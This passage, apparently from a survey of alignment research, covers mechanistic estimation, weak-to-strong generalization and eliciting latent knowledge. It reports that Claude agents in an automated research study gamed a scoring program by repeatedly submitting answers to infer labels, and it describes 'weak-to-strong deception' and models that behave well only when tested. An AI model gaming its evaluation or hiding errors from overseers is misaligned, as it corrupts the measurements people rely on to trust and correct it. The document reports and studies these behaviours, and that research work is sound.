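Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to use such explanations to raise an alarm when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. It has fared worse than the rest of the programme, and by 2026 it was mostly on hold, according to a staff member's account published by the Alignment Research Center. Nobody had managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the writer couldn't begin to describe how it would work.

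The Center's current target is easier to measure. Its matching sampling principle, from 2025, says that for any type of network there is a method of estimating the average output from the network's structure that does at least as well as running it on random inputs. If the sampler is allowed 1/ε² runs, the method must take no more than roughly the same time and achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output).

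If ε is 0.01, for example, the sampler gets 10,000 runs, and its typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation. The method may use a short explanation of the network. Since the explanation could contain the answer, the full principle requires the method to give good estimates across many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The method also has to be "mechanistic", a word the Center has not fully defined. Roughly, it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations. Suppose the only available explanation predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 combinations tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would correct the explanation's prediction only for the tested combinations and estimate 100/1,048,576, or about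 0.0001, until someone supplied a better explanation. This approach is sensible if the network may have learned to behave well whenever anyone is testing it, though it would be strange for an ordinary network.

### What the new methods can do so far

*Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, describes some earlier attempts to estimate the probability of very rare outputs from small language models (transformers with one to four layers). Methods that used the models' internals beat simple random sampling. Methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the rare output did better than methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity. The team then turned to theory and even simpler networks.

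In 2025 the Center reported a method that matched sampling at estimating the size of the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap. The Center had also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

The strongest result so far came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a fixed function. The researchers used the function max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their method works through the network one layer at a time:

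1. Start with the known statistics of the inputs, which are independent and follow a bell curve.
2. Calculate the approximate statistics of the first layer, such as the averages, the variances and the ways in which groups of outputs vary together.
3. Use these to calculate the statistics of the next layer, and continue to the end.
4. Report the average of the final output.

Suppose a unit in the first layer has two inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and weights of 3 and 4. Its weighted sum, z, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of max(z, 0) is then 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, which can be calculated without running the unit. In later layers the sums no longer follow an exact bell curve, and the method tracks the most important deviations.

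For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε, while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, in tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30% with about as much arithmetic as N samples would need. Sampling is almost useless for events that rare, and safety researchers want to catch models that misbehave only in rare circumstances.

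These networks had random weights and had not been trained. The theoretical guarantee holds on average over such networks as they become very wide. The method works less well on deeper networks. It also often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised it for their hardware. They also trained one small network to imitate another using only these estimates, which worked but did not beat ordinary training. Training creates patterns that would have to be specified for the method to track them, and the Center expects this to be much harder.

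Even tiny trained networks are still hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that have learned simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. They think the field will need to be able to explain networks with a few hundred parameters fairly easily before it can hope to explain language models with billions.

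The Center has a theoretical reason for watching structure form during training instead of studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would not help. However, a Center staff member wrote in 2026 that the Center did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

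Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, describes its programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by gradient descent, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

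He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. On that estimate, methods that fail the worst-case test will more likely than not keep working until then, at least in principle. He also sees a very good chance that the methods won't fundamentally break down but developers will still fail to apply them well enough.

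## What do experiments with weak supervisors and strong models show?

Nobody can yet watch people supervise a broadly superhuman model, so guesses about when present methods will break down are hard to test. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a substitute for this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained large language models on labels produced by much smaller ones, which took the place of human overseers. The large model is more capable than its overseer, as a superhuman model would be, but the researchers have the correct answers and can check what the training produced.

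### From weak labels to a score

The experiment has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half. Some of its labels are wrong.
3. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do when training brings out everything it knows.

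The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 78%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has recovered 18 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

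It isn't obvious that the PGR should ever be above zero, because training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. With unlimited data, a perfect fit to those labels would give a PGR of exactly 0. The hope was that a large model already understands the task from pre-training, so the labels only need to indicate which task it is. When a student outperforms its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization.

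The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 existing datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater had preferred. Developers use such predictions as the reward in RLHF, so this task is the closest of the three to alignment practice.

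| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some narrow gaps | Intermediate models, especially for large students |
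| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the dialogues, which added 10–20 points |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but they usually stayed far below the ceiling. In chess, with the same supervisor, a larger student recovered less of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling than a smaller one did.

The confidence loss makes it easier for the student to disagree. Ordinary training pulls the student's answer towards the supervisor's label w, a probability between 0 and 1. The confidence loss pulls it towards

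(1 − α)w + αs,

where s is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight it gets. Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that an answer is correct and the student gives 90%, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student therefore learns to answer "correct" although its supervisor leaned the other way. The same arithmetic strengthens a confident mistake, and the method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was not much larger than the supervisor.

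With intermediate models, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on. This is a small-scale version of a chain in which each generation of AI helps people align its successor. In chess, plain training worked when the gap between supervisor and student was narrow but not when it was wide. Adding two intermediate steps kept accuracy rising with the size of the student. Intermediate steps helped only slightly on language tasks in early trials and not at all in reward modelling, so the method doesn't work in general, at least in this form.

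### Why reward modelling did worst

Burns and colleagues list the poor result in reward modelling as an open question. Part of the problem is that the student copies the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy rose early in training, but this copying lowered it again before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, though finding that moment requires the correct labels. The equivalent gain on language tasks was about 15 points, so copying alone doesn't explain why reward modelling came last.

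A better explanation is that the base models had no clear concept of what raters want from a chatbot. Many of the language tasks resemble material on the web, and the largest models did about as well on them with five examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning. When the researchers first trained the student to continue the chatbot dialogues, without showing it any ratings, the PGR in reward modelling rose by 10–20 points. When they also stopped training at the ideal point, it reached roughly 30–40%, comparable to the other tasks. The weak labels apparently worked better once the student had more relevant knowledge.

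This evidence is suggestive at best, because people or stronger models wrote some of the dialogues, and the student may have learned useful information from them. But if the explanation is right, pre-training would help least with the concept that RLHF is supposed to teach. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

### How supervision by people might differ

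Burns and colleagues point out that a superhuman model may imitate people more easily than their student models imitated small supervisor models. Pre-training on human text teaches a model much about what people say and where they go wrong, but it doesn't teach the model to predict a smaller network's mistakes. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. This result is encouraging only if future models also have difficulty imitating their overseers.

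To test the opposite extreme, the researchers made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" On a set of language tasks, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A real model would rarely be given its overseer's answer, but one that could predict that answer well enough, like the human simulator in the vault example, would be in much the same position.

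How much the student improves on its supervisor also depends on the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. In a simplified experiment, the researchers gave the supervisor only some of the features that the student could use, so the student could reproduce its answers perfectly. The student improved little on the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became far more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

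The other difference is that the student's human-written training text already contains many correct answers to simple science questions, perhaps including near-copies of the test questions. A weak supervisor may only have to elicit answers the student learned from that text. Superhuman knowledge would not be in the text, and it might be harder to elicit.

Burns and colleagues checked this with image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet, a much older network that classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, labelled the training images. The better of the two students reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. The student's pre-training included no category labels, so memorized labels can't explain the gain. But people had chosen the categories and could see them in the pictures. The experiment therefore makes leakage a less likely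 explanation for the main results, but it doesn't show that a weak supervisor can bring out knowledge no person has.

### When can a student surpass its teacher?

Theorists have since tried to explain why a student trained to copy a flawed teacher can outperform it. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a simple rule as the teacher. The rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly and learn nothing else. A student that starts from a pre-trained language model's representation of the text does better than the rule on the reviews the rule labels, and reasonably well on the rest.

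Their explanation is that the better student can't fit the rule's mistakes without making other mistakes. The rule mislabels "an incredible waste of time" as positive. Suppose nine very similar reviews, such as "a horrible waste of an evening", are correctly labelled negative. A student that treats similar reviews alike has to give all ten the same answer. "Negative" matches nine of the ten labels, so the student learns to give that answer, which corrects the rule's mistake.

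If the rule had mislabelled nine of the ten reviews, the same student would have learned the error. The outcome depends on whether the teacher's mistakes are scattered among cases it gets right or cover a whole group of similar cases. If people mistook every glass copy for the diamond, the student would have no similar, correctly labelled cases to counteract the error.

Another line of theory relates the student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher, which the researchers call misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic result as

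student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the link between misfit and improvement to other measures of error.

Misfit is appealing for oversight because anyone can measure it without an answer key, by comparing the student's answers with the teacher's. But a student can also disagree with the teacher by making new mistakes. The inequality accounts for this with ε, and when ε is as large as the misfit, the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement. An overseer who can't check answers would need some other reason to think that ε is small.

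Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simple mathematical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on its own pre-training for features too hard for the teacher to capture. They also show that a student can improve on its teacher merely because its training discourages complicated fits more strongly than the teacher's did. This gain is real but has little to do with hidden knowledge in the student.

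Dung and Mai (2025) mention a related explanation in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, in which the student learns from examples containing simple patterns that the supervisor can also detect. For instance, if the supervisor is a rule that labels reviews containing "horrible" as bad, a sarcastic review that includes the word could teach the student that sarcasm signals a bad review, even though the rule can't recognise sarcasm. If no sarcastic review included the word, the student couldn't learn the connection this way.

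Success may also drop off abruptly as supervision gets worse. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) studies an idealised case in which the teacher's labels are barely better than random guesses. As the problem grows, the student either generalises successfully or ends up guessing at random. Real language models are far from this case, but if anything similar happens in them, good results with slightly weak supervisors would be a poor guide to results with much weaker ones.

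### Good behaviour where the supervisor can see

A student model can outperform its supervisor on average and still make mistakes mainly where the supervisor wouldn't notice them. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in students trained on two conflicting goals. A weak model supervised the student on harmlessness, while a second training signal pulled against that goal, for example by rewarding helpfulness. Some loss of harmlessness was to be expected, so the researchers examined whether it occurred mainly in cases where the weak model wouldn't notice it.

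The researchers compared each student with a copy trained on harmlessness alone, and picked out the cases that the copy got right and the student got wrong. They then calculated the share of these cases that were known to the strong model but not to the weak supervisor. A case counted as known to a model if the model's confidence in the right answer exceeded a threshold.

Yang and colleagues found such cases, a pattern they call weak-to-strong deception, in almost all their experiments. The share of these cases grew with the gap between the models, and adding an intermediate model reduced it somewhat.

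"Deception" is a strong word for this, since the score measures where errors fall but not why they occur. The score also doesn't adjust for how many cases only the student knows. A student that knows much more than its supervisor has more of these cases, so even random errors would fall there more often. This could explain part of the trend with size. But the result is worrying even if the model isn't scheming. Training on a supervisor's labels discourages errors the supervisor can recognise but does little to prevent others, so a competing goal can cause errors the supervisor would miss, and a high average PGR could hide them.

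### Asking less of the supervisor

Researchers have responded to flawed labels by using fewer of them. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. Above 0.8, it learns from its own answer. Below that, it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 (from 2019) supervising Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, the PGRs were:

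| Dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| CosmosQA (common sense in reading) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

On BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than GPT-2 (62.2% against 64.9%). Reinforcing a model's confident answers evidently does harm when those answers are wrong. The selective method did best on all three datasets, though it recovered only 15% of the gap on BoolQ. It also requires training the strong model to estimate whether it can answer a question correctly, using other datasets whose correct answers are available. This estimate carried over from science questions to reading, common sense and mathematics, all areas where people can check the answers.

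A weak supervisor might also do better as a critic than as a source of answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic can help without knowing the solution, for example by pointing out that a condition is missing. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with comments from a model about a quarter of its size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

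Some of the improvement on IFEval probably came from the second attempt itself. The researchers also let the strong model try each task 16 times and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 77.8% of tasks without criticism and 90.8% with it. The rate was still 88.0% when they gave the model a comment chosen because it had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such a comment existed. On GPQA Diamond, the worst comments eliminated the gain.

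Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would have after reading the criticism. They kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Average accuracy on IFEval peaked at 68.7%, without any criticism at test time. On a set of 121 GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.3% after ten. Although the critic didn't need the right answers, the training procedure required them to filter comments and identify the best round. Questions that nobody can check would require a different filter.

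Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, don't have the student copy the weak model's answers at all. They use what reinforcement learning *changed* in the weak model. For each possible next word (strictly, word fragment), they calculate

log(probability after the training) − log(probability before it).

If the training raised a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the student gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, for using that word. If the training lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the student gets a penalty of about 0.7. The student receives these rewards and penalties as it writes its own solutions, and a further penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

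When the student is already better than its teacher, it matters whether the student imitates the teacher or learns from how reinforcement learning changed the teacher. One student scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its teacher scored 51.3% even after reinforcement learning. Imitating the teacher on the student's own solutions lowered the student's score to about 50%, while learning from the change in the teacher raised it to 63.1%.

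This is an impressive way to reuse training that took little compute, but the weak model had learned from mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Feng and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the change in a model's probabilities is equivalent to the reward that produced it, whatever that reward was for. If the weak model had earned its reward by impressing a careless grader, the method would pass on that habit too.

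### Claude agents search for better methods

In spring 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to search for weak-to-strong methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. Each agent could propose ideas, train models and read what the others had found. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. Both had to learn to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's student models had done worst.

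Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents nearly closed the gap, reaching 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic, this took 800 hours of agents' work and cost about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the researchers were adjusting known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the fact that a sensible preference shouldn't depend on the order of the replies. If a model gives a 90% probability that reply A is better than reply B, it should give 10% that B is better than A after the two swap places. The method looks for a pattern in the student's internal activity that behaves this way, gives more weight to training examples on which that pattern and the weak label agree, and then rewards the student for confident, consistent answers. The consistency test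 needs no correct labels, but a model that reliably preferred flattering replies would also pass it.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to a scoring program unlimited times, so they changed one answer at a time and inferred the correct label from whether the PGR rose. They tried many random starting points for training and kept whichever happened to score highest. On a set of programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked instead of using the supervisor or the student's knowledge. The headline figure of 0.97 may therefore result partly from repeated access to the test.

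Better evidence comes from datasets that the agents had not used in their search. The researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and programming questions, adjusting only the settings. The best idea worked on both, but the other failed on programming because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse there than on mathematics.

For its trial at production scale, the team used a method that had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, which was not the best result. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines that estimate with the strong model's own view. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw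 out those preferences properly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that any of the agents' methods helps a production model. In a later study, from August 2026, Anthropic had Claude work on ten alignment failures, including deception.

### Does a high PGR measure honesty?

The student and the ceiling model start as copies of the same base model, so the difference in their performance reflects what training brought out, not simply capability. A low performance gap recovered (PGR) may therefore mean that the student could have given better answers than it did, which makes PGR relevant to latent knowledge.

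But PGR is calculated entirely from accuracy, and two students with the same accuracy can make different errors. Suppose that on 100 questions, the supervisor gets 60 right, the ceiling model gets 90, and two students each get 78, giving both a PGR of 0.6. The first student's 22 errors are all copied from the supervisor, and the second's are unrelated to the supervisor's. The first student looks like a partial human simulator, while the second may be sincerely mistaken. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure how often a student agrees with its supervisor's *mistakes*, as Burns and colleagues also did.

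Even that comparison uses only the student's answers, which may be less accurate than the information inside the model. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. Its accuracy was 72% on the base model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels, noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's internal activity, but the model still didn't report all of them. In ELK, a reporter is supposed to recover this kind of information.

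The experiments also don't test models that have their own reasons to mislead. Burns and colleagues assume that base models will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals, and so won't be deceptive from the start. Their students were fine-tuned to give labels or chess moves and had nothing to gain by hiding an answer. A high PGR under those conditions is weak evidence about a student that does have something to gain. Burns and colleagues also list honesty among the abilities they would like to draw out of a superhuman model, but they describe it as judging whether a statement is true or false, which a model could do well for its developers while still lying to its users.

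When Collin Burns presented the work in December 2023, in a talk also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, someone in the audience asked how anyone would know, without an answer key, that a model had generalised as its human labellers intended. Burns said this was a really important question with no obvious answer. One idea was to check whether the training allows several ways of generalising that give very different predictions. If it does, people should probably not trust the result. This check would flag a problem with the engineer's code labels, but it wouldn't show whether the trained model reports on the code or predicts the engineer.

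## Does honesty learned on checkable questions extend to uncheckable ones?

Researchers can't grade a model's answers to questions nobody can answer. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) suggests that they instead set aside some questions they can answer and train a model as if they didn't know the answers.

His example is a model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar with a textbook and its answers about word meanings with a dictionary. But suppose they can't tell whether a French speaker sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone affects which words come next. The developers train it to answer accurately about grammar and definitions, and bilingual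 speakers then grade its answers about tone.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | ? |

Developers could also divide the questions by language, training on German and Spanish and testing on French, or by difficulty, training on school-level texts and testing on college-level ones. Models usually generalise better from thousands of categories, but Christiano wanted only three to five because the situation he cared about has few to learn from. These are questions people can answer quickly, questions that need careful thought, and questions on which even careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch. The model would then have to generalise to questions people never get right.

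### Why the held-out answers should be plausible

Suppose someone asks whether the author of a French sentence is angry or sad, and the model replies that "en colère" means "angry". Even a person who knows no French can see that this doesn't answer the question about the author's tone. Many such replies in the experiment would show only that the model hadn't learned what kind of answer people wanted.

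Christiano therefore proposed training the model to give plausible answers about tone, without rewarding it for accurate ones. After this training, the model's wrong answers would convince somebody who can't check them. The experiment then tests whether the model reports what it knows or makes up something convincing, which is what matters for honesty. If training rewarded accuracy on tone, tone would no longer be a held-out category.

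Plausibility training might also make the model more honest. Developers can ask about the same phrase in several contexts and penalise answers that conflict. With enough of these checks, telling the truth might be the easiest way to pass them all. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at roughly 50%.

In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one reader put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The reader worried that plausibility training would hide the problem, because a model could satisfy it by being completely honest, coherent but often wrong, or anything in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent under every check takes a lot of work, and that a model could hardly do so without understanding what people mean by the words. Both agreed that a negative result would not count against scalable oversight, which doesn't rely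 on honesty generalising in this way.

Christiano himself had a doubt about using translation. The web contains many honest answers to questions about French and few elaborate fabrications, so pre-training might already favour honesty there, but it would do less to favour honesty about things no person knows. He thought a more convincing test would be to have a program that plays StarCraft explain its own play without having read anything about the game.

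### From school science to college exams

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, divided questions by difficulty, using exam questions and puzzles instead of translation. In the main experiment, they put eight or ten easy questions with correct answers into the prompt of Llama-2-70B and tested it on hard questions. They compared the result with the same model's performance after seeing hard examples and after seeing none:

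supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

If a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have closed 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones. Across six human measures of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps, easy examples closed between 70% and 100% of this gap. They could even work better than hard examples if people mislabelled more of the hard ones, for instance 20% against 10%.

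Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. But the effect weakened as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the questions grew. On college-level science questions, the recovered share was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

The experiment measured accuracy rather than honesty. People had reliably labelled all the hard questions, so none was beyond the overseer, and Hase and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pre-training.

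### Searching for truth without labels

If people can't label hard questions, perhaps they can find the answers in the model's internal activity. Researchers do this with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to that activity. In 2022, Collin Burns and three colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without correct answers. It works roughly as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
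2. Record the model's internal activity for both versions, and subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there.
3. Train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", by making

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

as small as possible.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the total is 0.01. If it gives 0.9 to both, which is contradictory, the total is 1.45. The second term prevents the probe from always giving 0.5, which would be consistent but useless. The formula does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so researchers need labelled examples or another clue to tell which is which.

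CCS did better on ten datasets than simply asking the model. But other properties besides truth also reverse between "Yes" and "No". Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can pick up other prominent features (recounted in Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*). If the prompt mentioned a character's opinion, for example, the probe could learn whether each answer agreed with the character.

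A probe that predicts what a human observer would believe can satisfy the consistency formula perfectly, because the observer's belief also reverses between "Yes" and "No". Consistency alone therefore can't distinguish a model's own view from its overseer's, which is a serious problem for uncheckable questions.

### Alice and Bob

A more direct test needs a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 of these by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, the model learned to label a sum true only if its first digit was one too high, as in "314 + 25 = 439".

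The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and then applied them to Bob's hard questions. The correct answer and the answer the model is about to give differ in Bob's prompts but are the same in Alice's, so a probe trained on Alice's could learn to detect either. The vault example has the same ambiguity, because a truthful reporter and a human simulator fit the same labels.

The probes mostly detected the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which is how often a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best method averaged 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's own labels and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels for Alice. It recovered about three-quarters of the gap between those two probes.

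Probes on the middle layers usually found the correct answer, but some on later layers matched Bob's answers instead. The researchers chose the earliest layer whose probe did almost as well on Alice's easy questions as the best layer's probe. An overseer could do the same, because this rule requires no labels for the hard questions.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when trained on everybody's questions, which is how its inventors intended it to be used. It did worse here when its training included hard questions, even though the ability to learn from them directly is the main attraction of a method that needs no labels.

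Mallen and colleagues only treated the hard questions as if they were beyond the overseer. They say that using questions experts can't answer would be impractical, because nobody could score the probes. Bob's mistakes also followed simple rules that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, and the same fine-tuning trained the model to give Alice correct answers. A model that had learned to predict its overseers' beliefs from the start might not represent the truth in a form that is as easy to probe.

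### Letting a model label its own training data

The models in those experiments are now several generations old. More recent work has returned to training without labels, with better results. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pre-trained model label a set of examples and then fine-tune it on its own labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation, looks for labels that make

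α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

as large as possible, where α is a weight. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the labels.

For example, the algorithm might have to label four statements as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Only one statement in each pair can be true, so there are four possible sets of labels. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when honesty and correct code are labelled more harmless, but 0.5 when honesty and cheating are, the log probabilities sum to about −0.4 and −2.8, so the algorithm chooses the first set over the second.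 Labelling lying and cheating as more harmless would also be consistent, but it wouldn't fit what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

Checking every possible set of labels would take too long for a real dataset, so the algorithm starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one at a time. It fixes any contradictions, keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck.

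| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from people) |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

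CCS reached only 67%, 63% and 53% on the first three tasks. Anthropic's researchers also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. Another Anthropic reward model gave that assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels. The first assistant did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code.

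The blog task comes closest to a question that the overseer cannot answer. Five people who read the posts identified the bloggers' gender correctly only 60% of the time, and the researchers could score the model only because the bloggers had stated it. The method therefore drew out answers that these readers could not reliably judge, rather than reproducing the readers' own answers. But the result is better evidence about superhuman skill than about honesty, because the model had no reason to hide its guess and the readers' mistakes may have followed no pattern that it could easily predict.

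The method also finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and the method did no better than chance.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Labels are coherent if a pre-trained model can describe them briefly, and choosing the briefest description guards against overfitting. The theory explains why a model's own labels can match correct ones, but it does not establish whether truth or human opinion has the briefer description, which is the central issue for questions that people get wrong.

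### Where coherence fails

Canavan and colleagues built tests in which other features compete with truth. They compared label-free probes and prompting methods with probes trained on easy questions. They didn't run Wen and colleagues' algorithm, but they included a related method that takes less compute, in which a model uses its own answers from each round as examples for the next.

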